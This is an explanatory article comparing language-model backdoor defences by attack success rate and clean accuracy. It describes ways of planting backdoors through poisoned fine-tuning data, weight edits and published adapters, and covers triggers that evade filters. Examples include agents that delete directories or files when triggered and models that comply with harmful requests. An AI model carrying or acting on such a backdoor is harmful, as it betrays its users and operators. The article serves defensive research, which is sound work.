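# Comparing backdoor defences for language models: attack success against clean accuracy

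## What do attack success rate and clean accuracy measure in a backdoored model?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model might give a wrong answer the attacker chose, insert the attacker's text, or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A defence has to stop this behaviour without making the model's ordinary answers worse. Researchers usually measure how well the backdoor still works with the attack success rate (ASR) and the quality of ordinary answers with clean accuracy, both given as percentages.

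### Triggers, and how a backdoor gets in

The oldest triggers are odd strings, such as "cf" typed in front of a film review, but many later ones look like normal writing. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni et al., 2025) lists full stops changed to exclamation marks, sentences with reordered clauses, exam questions reworded in mock-Shakespearean English, and pairs of questions spread over two conversation turns. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) adds themes, cues in another language and numerical vectors fed to the model in place of words. It recommends thinking of a trigger as a condition on the input, which need not be a string. A filter that looks for strange words will therefore miss many triggers.

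Li and colleagues distinguish four ways to plant a backdoor, according to what the attacker can access. The most common assumption in the literature is that the attacker adds bad examples to the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. In a "dirty-label" attack, the attacker also changes the labels, for example by inserting the trigger into a negative review and marking it positive. A "clean-label" attack is harder to spot because the trigger goes only into examples that already have the desired label. An attacker with access to the weights can skip training and edit them directly. A third route is to publish a finished model, or a small add-on file of weights called an adapter, for people to download. Finally, some companies fine-tune models for customers, in which case the attacker only needs to upload data.

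A tester who does not know the trigger has very little to notice, because the backdoor's effect depends on the poisoned weights and the trigger together. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* by running a clean and a poisoned model on both clean and triggered inputs. They measured how much the model's raw score for the attacker's label rose relative to its score for the true label. In three dirty-label attacks on a news-classification task, the trigger shifted this margin by only 0.3 to 0.7 in the clean model, and the poisoned weights shifted it by 0.0 to 2.9 on clean text. Together they shifted it by 15 to 27, and at least 86.6% of that shift came from the combination.

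### Who defends, and with what

The defender in most of what follows is an operator who runs a model that somebody else trained. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing the Trigger*, set out this situation explicitly. Their operator hosts the weights and can read and alter the model's internal computations as it runs, but knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's goal and has no examples of poisoned input. (They are also the designers of a defence for this situation, which the first version of their preprint calls TIGS and the revised version calls TIARA. Their measurements are tests of their own product.)

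Cleaning a model's weights by retraining requires trusted data, computing time and a separate round of optimisation for every checkpoint (saved copy of the model). Fan and colleagues tested several repair methods, including BEEAR, which used 1,000 clean examples for each combination of model, attack and task, and W2SDefense, which used 10,000. An operator who downloaded the model may have neither the data nor the staff, and replacing a model already in service is disruptive.

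Zhou and colleagues are sceptical of relying on the operator. They argue that users have no realistic way of knowing that their model contains a backdoor, so the provider should build in protection beforehand. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it does not help someone who already has the suspect model. An operator who cannot tell whether there is a backdoor must leave the defence on for all traffic, even though nearly all of it will contain no trigger and the model may be harmless. Any loss in ordinary performance therefore affects almost every user.

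### The two rates

The definitions are simple fractions, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives them in the standard form:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs on which the attack succeeds}}{\text{all triggered inputs}} \times 100\%$$

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{trigger-free inputs answered correctly}}{\text{all trigger-free inputs}} \times 100\%$$

Suppose a tester has 1,000 triggered prompts and 1,000 clean ones. The undefended model does what the attacker wants on 970 of the triggered prompts and answers 820 of the clean ones correctly, so its ASR is 97% and its clean accuracy is 82%. With a defence, the counts fall to 150 and 790, which gives the defence an operating point of (15%, 79%) at this setting and a utility loss of 3 percentage points. Subtracting this loss from the 82-point fall in ASR would not give the defence's net benefit, because the two percentages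 describe different sets of prompts and how often users will meet the trigger in practice is unknown.

The attacker also wants clean accuracy to be high, because a backdoored model that fails ordinary tests gets discarded. A good clean score is therefore no evidence that a model is safe.

When the attacker's target is also the correct answer, ASR can count a correct response from a model with no backdoor as a successful attack. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by defining the attack only over inputs whose true label differs from the target.

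A more serious problem is that a failed attack does not always mean a good answer. In the count above, the defended model did not do what the attacker wanted on 850 triggered prompts, but it may have answered many of them with nonsense. *Critical-CoT* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that reason step by step, scores attacked inputs twice, once for whether the final answer matches the attacker's target and once for whether it matches the truth. Without the second score, a defence that gives garbled answers to every triggered prompt looks excellent, because its ASR is close to zero and the clean test contains no triggered prompts.

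An ASR also covers only the attacks that the tester included. Zeng and colleagues ran existing defences against dirty-label and clean-label data poisoning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. BEEAR cut the ASR of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% on average but left clean-label attacks at around 90%. RepGuard did the reverse, with 30.6% on clean-label attacks and 91.7% on dirty-label ones. If only one kind of attack had been tested, one defence would have looked strong and the other useless.

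### What counts as a successful attack

The numerator of the ASR depends on what the attacker is after, and the rule for counting differs accordingly. The first version of the preprint by Fan and colleagues states its rules by dataset:

- On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, an attack succeeds only if the model's final number is exactly the wrong number that the attacker chose in advance. Any other wrong number counts as a failed attack.
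- On UltraChat, a set of general instructions and dialogues, the response must contain the attacker's exact payload string or the stylistic marker that the trigger calls for.
- On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations for training models to be helpful and harmless, success means complying with a harmful request. A program decides this by looking for standard phrases of refusal.

The first rule, a string match, is strict, hard to dispute and reproducible, though it would miss an attack that conveyed the same message in other words. The refusal rule is the least reliable. A response counts as compliance if it declines in unusual language, or if it rambles without declining or helping. A response that opens with an apology and then supplies the instructions counts as a refusal. The rules also have a small gap, because they specify particular attacks for the first two datasets, while the same version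 reports results on all three for BadChain, an attack that plants a false step in the model's reasoning. Presumably the UltraChat rule applied to it there too.

Other papers use a second language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) does so for two planted behaviours, abusive replies and refusals without a valid reason. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has an external model grade how strongly a response expresses the sentiment the attacker wanted, while the other papers record only a yes or no. These differences can reverse the conclusion about whether a defence works. If a defence made a model refuse everything, its ASR would be zero under the HH-RLHF rule but close to 100% under a rule that treats groundless refusal as the attack. An ASR of 10% in one paper may therefore not be comparable to 10% in another.

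### Why clean utility is harder to pin down

Clean accuracy can only be measured on questions with right answers. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key, so researchers use other measures of performance on trigger-free inputs. Clean utility is the general term for all such measures, including clean accuracy. Three measures matter here, and they fail in different cases.

Fan and colleagues score GSM8K's 1,319 test questions by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if the final number is right. Exact match is easy to compute and objective, but it gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. GSM8K also tests only arithmetic word problems, and a defence might preserve performance on those while making the model worse at following a complicated instruction. With 1,319 questions and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error of a single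 score is about 1.1 points, so a one-point difference between two defences means little unless the comparison is paired question by question.

For open-ended prompts (2,000 from UltraChat and 1,000 from HH-RLHF) Fan and colleagues measure embedding similarity. A separate program turns the model's response and a reference response from a clean model into two lists of numbers, $\mathbf{e}_{\text{gen}}$ and $\mathbf{e}_{\text{ref}}$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

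$$S = \frac{\mathbf{e}_{\text{ref}} \cdot \mathbf{e}_{\text{gen}}}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_{\text{ref}} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_{\text{gen}} \rVert}$$

Fan and colleagues call the average over all prompts, times 100, semantic consistency. It measures whether the response is about the same things as the reference. The score barely changes when a wrong dosage replaces the correct one in an otherwise identical paragraph, and it falls when a good answer takes a different approach from the reference. It is not a percentage, so a score of 88 does not mean that 88% of the answers were acceptable. In the revised version, the undefended models average only 90.0, so the practical ceiling is well below 100 and a two-point drop is larger than it looks. Fan and colleagues call the measure a coarse proxy and treat small differences as only suggestive.

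The third approach is to ask another model which of two responses is better, without telling it which is which. In the first version of the preprint, GPT-4 compared responses from the undefended model with responses from the same model under TIGS, on 200 clean prompts from each of the two open-ended datasets. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, because model judges tend to favour a response for its position. Fan and colleagues recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed.

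| Clean prompts | Defended response better | Tie | Undefended response better |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (helpfulness) | 4.5% | 83.5% | 12.0% |
| HH-RLHF (harmlessness) | 3.0% | 88.5% | 8.5% |

The tie column mixes pairs that the judge found equal with pairs on which it contradicted itself, and a contradiction is a sign of an unreliable judge, not of equal quality. Fan and colleagues are therefore somewhat generous when they read the ties as responses with no perceptible loss of quality and conclude that the defence disturbs the model very little. Leaving out ties, the judge preferred the undefended model on 24 UltraChat prompts and the defended one on 9. If there were no real difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur between one and two times in a hundred. The defence therefore probably reduces quality on ordinary instructions, which Fan and colleagues attribute to occasional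 trouble with demanding formats.

The size of that drop in quality remains unclear. This kind of judge records which response is better but not by how much, so a misplaced bullet point counts the same as a ruined answer, and "12.0% losses" cannot be converted into points of clean accuracy. It would help to know how often the judge prefers one of two responses sampled from the same untouched model, because losses at that rate would not indicate any damage. The revised version repeats the exercise with GPT-4.1 and adds a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. There the defended response was equal or better in 81.0% to 91.5% of pairs across four audits, so it lost up to 19.0% of the time.

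### Attention rows

The defences that Fan and colleagues compare most closely work inside a part of the model called attention. Language models of this type consist of a stack of layers, and each layer contains a number of attention heads that work in parallel. In a head, every token gives a score to each token it can read, namely itself and those before it. The score is the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the token that is reading and one from the token it reads, divided by a constant. A function called the softmax then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into weights:

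$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. They form the reading token's attention row in that head, and the head's output for that token is the weighted average of the information at each position it reads.

This made-up row is for a token that reads four others, including the candidate trigger "cf". In the first case, the head treats "cf" as an ordinary word. In the second, the backdoor has raised the score of "cf" from 1 to 4 and changed nothing else.

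| Token read | Score, ordinary | Weight | Score, backdoor active | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cf | 1 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.83 |
| movie | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.04 |
| is | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.02 |
| great | 2 | 0.53 | 2 | 0.11 |

Because of the exponential, a moderate increase in one score makes it dominate the whole row. The head now passes on mostly "cf" instead of mostly "great".

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) reports a similar pattern in real backdoored text classifiers. When the trigger was present, some attention heads moved their weight to it from a telling word such as "brilliant", and others moved it from separators or uninformative words. Removing those heads improved accuracy on poisoned samples, which suggests that they carry part of the effect. Lyu also found that attacks succeeded more often at almost every level of poisoning when they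 trained several heads to concentrate on the trigger. These results cover some heads in fairly small models, so they do not show that every backdoor works through attention. They do make it reasonable to try flattening attention rows, for instance by multiplying all scores by a factor below one before the softmax (temperature scaling).

### Two families of defence

Some defences repair a backdoored model by changing its weights once, before deployment, while others leave the weights alone. Fine-pruning, one of the older repairs, removes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean inputs, then trains the model a little further on clean data. BEEAR alternates between finding internal disturbances that push the model towards the attacker's behaviour and training the model to behave safely despite them. Repairs don't slow the model's responses, but they need clean data and someone who can run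 the training.

The other family of defences leaves the weights unchanged and acts during inference, while the model is answering. ONION deletes words that make a sentence less fluent. According to Zhou and colleagues, this works against single odd words but poorly against triggers made of whole sentences or syntax. Other methods put worked examples of good behaviour before the prompt, paraphrase the input several times and take a vote, or, like TIGS, rewrite attention rows during the forward pass. These defences slow the model down. In the revised preprint, the added delay ranges from 12.9% for the attention method to more than 400% for paraphrasing and voting.

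Both families of defence reduced ordinary performance in that comparison. Undefended models averaged 85.4% on GSM8K, while models with one of the four repairs or six inference-time defences scored between 78.7% and 83.4%.

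## Why does suppressing a backdoor usually cost ordinary performance, and must it?

Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy are measured on different inputs, so their definitions don't force a trade-off. A copy of the model trained on the same data minus the poisoned examples would have an ASR near zero and would answer ordinary questions just as well. Yet all ten defences that Fan and colleagues compared reduced clean accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't target the backdoor alone. They can delete words, alter weights or interrupt inputs that look suspicious, but the model needs some of those words and weights for ordinary tasks, and some of those inputs are harmless.

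### Deleting words that the model needed

ONION deletes words that make a sentence less fluent, and these can include useful ones. In "two hours of leaden dialogue", the least predictable word is probably "leaden", which is also the only word that expresses an opinion.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (*Patronus*, 2025) measured the damage on nine text-classification tasks. They planted backdoors in BERT, a small language model from 2018, and fine-tuned it for each task. The attack in the table below, NeuBA, ties trigger words to fixed internal outputs so that the backdoor survives the fine-tuning. The last column gives the ASR for a model with no backdoor, which is above zero because the model sometimes gives the attacker's chosen answer by mistake.

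| Task | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, ONION | ASR, no defence | ASR, ONION | ASR, model with no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 91.9% | 79.1% | 75.9% | 45.0% | 8.0% |
| SST-5 (the same, five grades) | 50.6% | 41.8% | 74.5% | 41.2% | 25.3% |
| Twitter posts | 94.6% | 87.5% | 26.9% | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 64.5% | 60.0% | 23.8% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| OLID (offensive posts) | 85.0% | 81.7% | 87.9% | 53.5% | 30.9% |
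| AG News (news topics) | 94.0% | 91.3% | 34.8% | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 93.0% | 90.6% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| Enron (spam emails) | 98.7% | 98.1% | 31.5% | 11.0% | 0.4% |
| Ling (spam emails) | 99.3% | 99.1% | 40.9% | 15.0% | 4.1% |

On SST-2, ONION lowered accuracy by 12.7 points and closed less than half of the gap between the backdoored model's ASR and that of a model with no backdoor. The percentages fit a test set of 872 sentences, so the loss amounts to 111 more wrong answers, far too many for chance. On the Twitter task, accuracy fell by seven points and the attack succeeded slightly more often than before. ONION did much better on the spam tasks, where it lowered ASR by more than 20 points and accuracy by at most 0.6. Text length probably explains much of the difference. A spam email contains dozens of clues, so removing a few words does little harm, while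 the sentiment of a one-sentence review may depend on a single adjective.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with two variants of another attack, POR. ONION's accuracy on SST-2 was 78.9% both times, almost the same as under NeuBA, although the attacks were much stronger (ASR near 100% without a defence, and 61% and 58% with it). The loss therefore comes from what ONION does to ordinary sentences and depends little on which backdoor the model contains. A clean model should lose about as much accuracy under ONION. These figures come from the designers of a rival defence and cover only one ONION setting. A less aggressive threshold would delete fewer words and lose less accuracy, but would presumably also stop fewer attacks.

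Deleting words at random gives a worse trade-off than selecting which ones to delete. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of a prompt's tokens. Masked diffusion models fill in a blank answer over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, but they read prompts like other models. A judge model scored answers to 256 clean prompts from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. Without deletion, a clean model and a backdoored one both passed more than 80% of the time. Deleting 10% or more of the tokens lowered the pass rate to below 70% for the clean model and below 60% for the backdoored one. Deleting less than 10% mostly left the attack success rate above 90%.

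Deleting tokens at random can be expected to reduce ordinary performance, because it removes the trigger only as often as it removes any other token. If a defender deletes a random tenth of the tokens, a one-token trigger survives nine times out of ten, while a 20-token question loses two tokens every time. The defender therefore can't remove most triggers without removing most of the question.

Paraphrasing also worked poorly when Cao and colleagues had another model reword each prompt before the backdoored model received it. The attack success rate fell only from 100% to 94.9%, while the pass rate dropped from 82.8% to 66.4%, or 42 fewer acceptable answers out of 256. In their published example, the trigger was an emoji, and the paraphraser kept it. Cao and colleagues designed the attack, so they had good reason to pick defences that fail against it. But the drop in the pass rate is too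 large to be noise, and any operator who reworded every prompt this way would see it too.

### Repairing weights that also do other work

The alternative is to leave the input alone and change the model. That would be cheap if the backdoor occupied a small region of the weights that did nothing else. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, looked for such a region in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta with 32 layers. Besides its attention heads, each layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that transforms each token's internal vector separately. Li and Kim trained the model on poisoned data and worked out how far this training had moved each weight. Then they undid the changes in one part of the model at a time and checked whether the trigger still worked:

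- With all the attention changes undone, the backdoor still worked.
- With all the MLP changes undone, it disappeared.
- With the MLP changes undone in fewer than 12 consecutive layers, it still worked, wherever in the model those layers were.
- With the MLP changes undone in 12 or more consecutive layers, it disappeared. Four to six layers were enough if the attention changes there went too.
- With the MLP changes shuffled between layers, it still worked.

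Li and Kim conclude that the model stores the link between trigger and behaviour many times over, in MLPs throughout the stack, and that attention mostly amplifies the trigger's signal. In Lyu's text classifiers, by contrast, removing certain attention heads weakened the backdoor. Li and Kim think the kind of model explains the difference, since backdoors in classifiers are often easier to localise.

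The evidence comes from one model and records each outcome only as "persists" or "eliminated", with no rates. Li and Kim also write that a few altered MLPs are enough to preserve the backdoor, which seems inconsistent with its disappearance after 12 layers are restored, when 20 altered layers remain. But if the result is even roughly right, it explains why local repairs fail. A defender would have to disturb more than a third of the layers, all of which also store facts, grammar and skills. Li and Kim could undo exactly the poisoned changes because they had the model from before the poisoning, which an ordinary defender lacks.

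Their own defence gets around this by planting several known backdoors in copies of the suspect model, comparing each copy with a counterpart trained only on clean data, and marking the components that change in the same way every time. They then remove or reset these components and lightly fine-tune the model "to restore its fluency". They report that the purified models keep their generative ability, but the need for fine-tuning suggests that the removal itself does damage.

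Gentler repairs do little damage but often leave the backdoor working. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, fine-pruning never lowered accuracy by more than 1.3 points against the first variant of POR, but the ASR stayed above 47% on seven of the nine tasks. Harsher repairs risk damaging ordinary performance. Li and Kim complain that some earlier defences depend on unrealistically large learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an openly available model from Alibaba, to install backdoors. At low learning rates, some of the backdoors never took hold. In six adapter runs at high rates, the backdoor worked every time, but the model could complete only 0% to 8% of its ordinary tasks. Removing a behaviour by fine-tuning relies on the same process, so the defender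 has to find a setting strong enough to remove the backdoor without ruining the model, and has no trigger to test it on.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* tested two defences against an attacker who builds the model and can therefore poison as much of the training data as they like. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that each token's internal vector changes consistently from layer to layer, because these changes are consistent on clean inputs and fluctuate on triggered ones. CleanGen leaves the weights alone and runs a trusted second model alongside. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces it with the trusted model's choice. After more than 1,000 evaluations, the paper concludes that both kinds of defence can suppress the backdoors, but only with a substantial drop in utility or a large amount of computation.

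Both designs could hurt ordinary answers. Some legitimate processing may involve abrupt changes between layers, and CROW's training would smooth these too. A model fine-tuned for legal work should give legal terms a higher probability than a general model does, and CleanGen could wrongly treat those higher probabilities as signs of an attack. The utility measure was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, which would detect lost knowledge but not clumsier writing or a poorer grasp of long instructions. MMLU scores could therefore understate the true loss.

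The paper also treats this loss as one of the attacker's four goals, "costliness", meaning that a defender who removes the backdoor should end up with a much worse model. The attacker can join the biased text to a normal, useful answer in each poisoned example, hoping that the model will learn the two together and a defender will struggle to remove one without the other. If this works, the loss in performance depends on both the attacker's choices and the quality of the defence.

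### False alarms

A defender can leave most users unaffected by giving each input a suspicion score and intervening only when the score passes a threshold. Any loss in ordinary performance then comes from harmless inputs that score above it.

Suppose that scores on clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and scores on triggered inputs follow one with mean 3 and the same variance. To flag 5% of clean inputs, the defender sets the threshold at 1.645. A triggered input falls below this only if it scores more than 1.355 below its own average, which happens about 9% of the time, so the screen catches 91% of attacks. In general, if $f$ is the share of clean inputs flagged, $d$ the distance between the means and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, the share of attacks caught is

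$$t = \Phi\big(d - \Phi^{-1}(1-f)\big)$$

The clean accuracy lost follows from simple bookkeeping. Unflagged inputs get the same answers as before. Among flagged clean inputs, let accuracy fall from $A$ to $A'$, and call the difference $h$, the harm per false alarm. Flagged inputs make up a share $f$ of clean traffic, so overall clean accuracy falls by

$$\Delta = f \times (A - A') = f \times h$$

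The table applies this to a model with 82% clean accuracy and an undefended ASR of 100%. It assumes that every caught attack fails and that the model is as accurate on flagged clean inputs as on other clean inputs. In the fourth column the system refuses to answer flagged inputs, so $h$ is 82 points. In the last column it answers them in a degraded mode that is 8 points less accurate.

| Clean inputs flagged | Attacks caught | ASR left | Accuracy lost, refusing | Accuracy lost, degraded answer |
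|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46% | 54% | 0.08 points | 0.01 points |
| 1% | 75% | 25% | 0.8 points | 0.08 points |
| 5% | 91% | 9% | 4.1 points | 0.4 points |

The closer a defence comes to stopping every attack, the more false alarms it must accept for each further gain. Between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 1%, each extra percentage point lets it catch about 32 more attacks in a hundred. Between 1% and 5%, each point adds about four, and between 5% and 20%, only 0.5.

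The table makes the degraded mode look better than it is. A response mild enough to do little harm to a clean answer may also fail to stop some of the attacks it is applied to. If it stops only a share $s$ of caught attacks, the ASR falls from 100% to $1 - ts$. At 5% false alarms, a response that stops 80% of caught attacks leaves an ASR of 27%, compared with 9% for refusal.

Triggered inputs are also likely to be rare. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, a million requests include 100 attacks. At a 1% threshold, the screen catches 75 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99% of the requests it flags are harmless. A screen for improbable text will disproportionately flag users whose requests contain rare names, dialect, code or typing errors, and the model may already do worse on these than on ordinary prose.

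Real detectors vary a great deal in how well they separate triggered inputs from clean ones. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them on 40 backdoored models, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs. The paper's own detector, UNMASK, caught 99.3% of triggered inputs on average, and the strongest of the other seven, all adapted from other kinds of model, caught 54.8%. ONION, used here as a detector, ranged from 12% to 59%. STRIP, which disturbs the input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, never caught more than 7% in the eight settings of one of the two attacks, compared with the 5% that flagging inputs at random would catch.

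UNMASK does better because it multiplies two measurements for each word: how much the predicted answer changes when the word is blanked out, and whether the surrounding text makes the word more or less likely. An ordinary keyword changes the answer but fits its context, while a typing error fits badly but barely changes the answer. A trigger scores high on both measurements. In one setting, the first measurement alone did no better than chance.

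On the normal model above, the weaker detector's 54.8% catch rate at 5% false alarms corresponds to means about 1.8 standard deviations apart, and UNMASK's 99.3% to means about 4.1 apart. If the defender could tolerate only 1% false alarms, the weaker detector would catch about 29% of attacks and UNMASK about 96%. These conversions are rough because real scores needn't be normal, but they show how much the loss of ordinary performance from screening depends on the detector.

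Setting a threshold that gives few false alarms also takes plenty of clean text. Wang and colleagues used the third-highest score among 50 clean prompts as their threshold, and on models with no backdoor the false-alarm rate on new prompts was between 5.2% and 7.6%. Finding where the top 0.1% of scores begins takes thousands of prompts, which an operator can collect from live traffic as long as hardly any of it contains the trigger.

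Screening individual words makes false alarms harder to avoid. If each word has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, a 200-word prompt has an 18% chance of at least one. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the threshold on the highest word score in each prompt, and they found no significant effect of prompt length in their tests. Methods that check thousands of attention rows per answer have the same problem.

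### Backdoors removed at little or no cost

Some defenders have removed backdoors with almost no measurable loss of ordinary performance. They had different knowledge and resources, and their tests of that performance differed in what they could detect.

Wang and colleagues use UNMASK to find the trigger word and then train the model to ignore it. They make a frozen copy of the backdoored model, the teacher, and train a second copy, the student, to match it. The teacher only ever gets prompts without the trigger, on which the poisoned model behaves normally. The student gets each prompt $x$ both with and without the trigger $w$. If $p^T_j$ and $p^S_j$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to each possible token at position $j$ of the answer, training minimises

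$$\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^T_j(x)\,\|\,p^S_j(x + w)\big) + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^T_j(x)\,\|\,p^S_j(x)\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are the same. The left-hand sum trains the student to answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger weren't there. The right-hand sum penalises any other change in its behaviour, so the training preserves ordinary performance while it breaks the link between the trigger and the backdoor behaviour.

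The average ASR fell from 95% to 1%. Utility, the average score from 1 to 5 that a judge model gave to answers on clean prompts, went from 3.57 to 3.56. Changes in individual settings ranged from a loss of 0.38 to a gain of 0.26. If the twelve reported settings are treated as independent, the standard error of the average change is about 0.04, so a true average loss of more than 0.1 is unlikely. This test could easily miss a loss confined to one model or one kind of question.

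These defenders had full access to the weights but only 512 clean prompts, without model answers. They began with no knowledge of the trigger, but UNMASK finds it by inspecting inputs, so at least one triggered prompt has to reach the model first. The defence may also reduce ordinary performance in a way that tests on trigger-free prompts miss. The student learns to disregard a particular word, and some triggers are useful words. Wang and colleagues tested detection with "please", "given" and "function" as triggers. A coding model that pays less attention to "function" might do worse on ordinary requests containing the word. The training inserts the word where it doesn't belong, so the student may learn to ignore only stray uses, but the reported scores don't show whether it does.

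Patronus, from Zhao and colleagues, does not require a triggered prompt. It searches for words that push many different inputs towards the same unusual internal output, which is how the NeuBA and POR backdoors work. The defender then fine-tunes the model on the ordinary task, adding copies of the examples that contain the suspected triggers but keep their correct labels. On SST-2 under NeuBA, accuracy stayed at 91.9% and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 75.9% to 10.1%, against 8.0% for a model with no backdoor. Over nine tasks and three attacks, accuracy rose by half a point on average and fell in only four of the 27 comparisons, by at most 0.7 points. The ASR was never more than four points above that of a model with no backdoor.

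With 872 test sentences, the standard error of one SST-2 score is about 0.9 points, so that task alone couldn't rule out a small loss. But the average gain across 27 comparisons makes a general loss implausible. The table lists identical figures for a rival defence, Recipe, on five tasks under two different attacks, which looks like a copying error. The Patronus result I describe doesn't depend on those rows.

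Patronus has other drawbacks. The defender needs labelled data for the task and full access to the weights. The most thorough search took about 25 minutes to an hour per model, and it looks for whole-word triggers in a fixed list of 7,000 words. Patronus also suits a classifier better than a chatbot, because a classifier performs one task and the fine-tuning data covers it. No dataset covers everything people ask a chatbot to do, so neither the fine-tuning nor the accuracy test would protect the abilities outside the data.

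Huang and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. They worked with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email and banking software. One of their backdoors makes the agent delete a directory when its instructions give the user's location as Reykjavik. The defender, who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour, installs a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

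Across 115 experiments, installing a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. After the unlearning step, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs where the model learned simply to continue the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs where it learned to announce the trigger and decline the malicious action.

Ordinary performance fell by about four points in the runs that taught the model to carry on with the task. Qwen3-8B completed only 50% to 69% of these tasks before, so the agent loses roughly one in every 12 to 17 of the tasks it could do, though Huang and colleagues call such shifts modest. The tests are small, with 26, 16 and 40 ordinary tasks in the three groups, and in the group of 16, one task is worth more than six points. For a single model tested on all 82 tasks, the standard error is around five points, so a four-point fall could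 be noise. The average over many runs is steadier, but it reuses the same 82 tasks and can't show damage to abilities they don't test.

### When the exchange is steep and when it nearly vanishes

In the two removals that reduced ordinary performance least, the defender had identified the trigger and had clean examples to keep the model's other behaviour steady while the weights changed. In the agent experiments, the defender had clean examples but only a substitute for the trigger, and the measured loss was larger. The models and tests differ too much for this gap to prove much, though it fits the general explanation. The defender can avoid a loss to the extent that they can change the response to the trigger and nothing else.

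Some defences reduce ordinary performance even when the trigger is known. In one of the poisoned coding models that Wang and colleagues studied, adding "Please" to a prompt could make the model produce a command that deletes files. A filter that blocked or edited every prompt containing "please" would affect a large share of polite users, but training the model to ignore the link between the word and the command need not. If the trigger is a topic, such as questions about a particular politician, filtering means refusing to discuss the politician at all, a loss the clean test would also miss.

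Suppressing a backdoor sacrifices the most accuracy when the defender can't separate it from ordinary behaviour, as with random deletion, or when the inputs have no redundant words, as with ONION on one-sentence reviews. The operator described by Fan and colleagues usually can't retrain, so the removal methods that lose little accuracy are mostly unavailable. The operator can still reduce the harm per intervention or the number of clean inputs it affects. Suppose a treatment, such as flattening attention, lowers accuracy by three points on the inputs it is applied to. Treating every input loses the full three points and reaches every attack, while treating only inputs above the threshold that flags 5% of clean inputs, in the example with means three apart, loses 0.15 points and misses 9% of attacks.

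## When does one defence beat another on a plot of attack success against accuracy?

Most defences have a setting that makes them stricter or more lenient, so one defence can produce many results. In the screening example, refusing flagged inputs left an attack success rate (ASR) of 54% and a clean accuracy of 81.9% at the loosest threshold. At the strictest, ASR was 9% and clean accuracy was 77.9%. Each pair is called an operating point. On a plot with ASR on the horizontal axis and clean accuracy on the vertical, the points for all thresholds trace a curve. A defender wants a point near the top left corner, where attacks fail and ordinary answers are correct.

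Some defences are adjusted through a training setting instead of a threshold. *PBP* (2024), which removes backdoors from malware detectors, describes defence as training for low error on clean data and high error on triggered data, with a parameter λ that sets the balance. *Heads of Security* (2026), which deals with prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads), trains each defence at several learning rates to vary the trade-off. A paper that reports only one pair of numbers per defence shows a single point on each defence's curve, and the position of that point depends on the chosen setting.

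### Dominance and the frontier

One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. *ESCROW* (2026), a paper about agents that carry out company procedures, writes the rule compactly. Let $\mathbf{o}(a)$ be the list of $a$'s scores, arranged so that higher is better, which here means $(-\text{ASR}, \text{accuracy})$. Then

$$a \succ b \iff \mathbf{o}(a) \ge \mathbf{o}(b) \ \text{ and } \ \mathbf{o}(a) \ne \mathbf{o}(b)$$

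where the inequality has to hold for each score separately. The points that nothing dominates form the frontier. For a single defence with many settings, the frontier is the lowest ASR it can reach at each level of clean accuracy. *ESCROW* calls its own frontier, which trades accuracy against cost, a "deployment menu" from which operators pick according to risk and budget.

Making a defence stricter usually moves it along its frontier without improving it. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes this trade-off between two variants of one defence for agents. Under one attack, the more aggressive variant had the lower ASR, 4.8%, but it scored 92.1% on ordinary tasks, compared with 94.8% for the other variant, so neither dominated.

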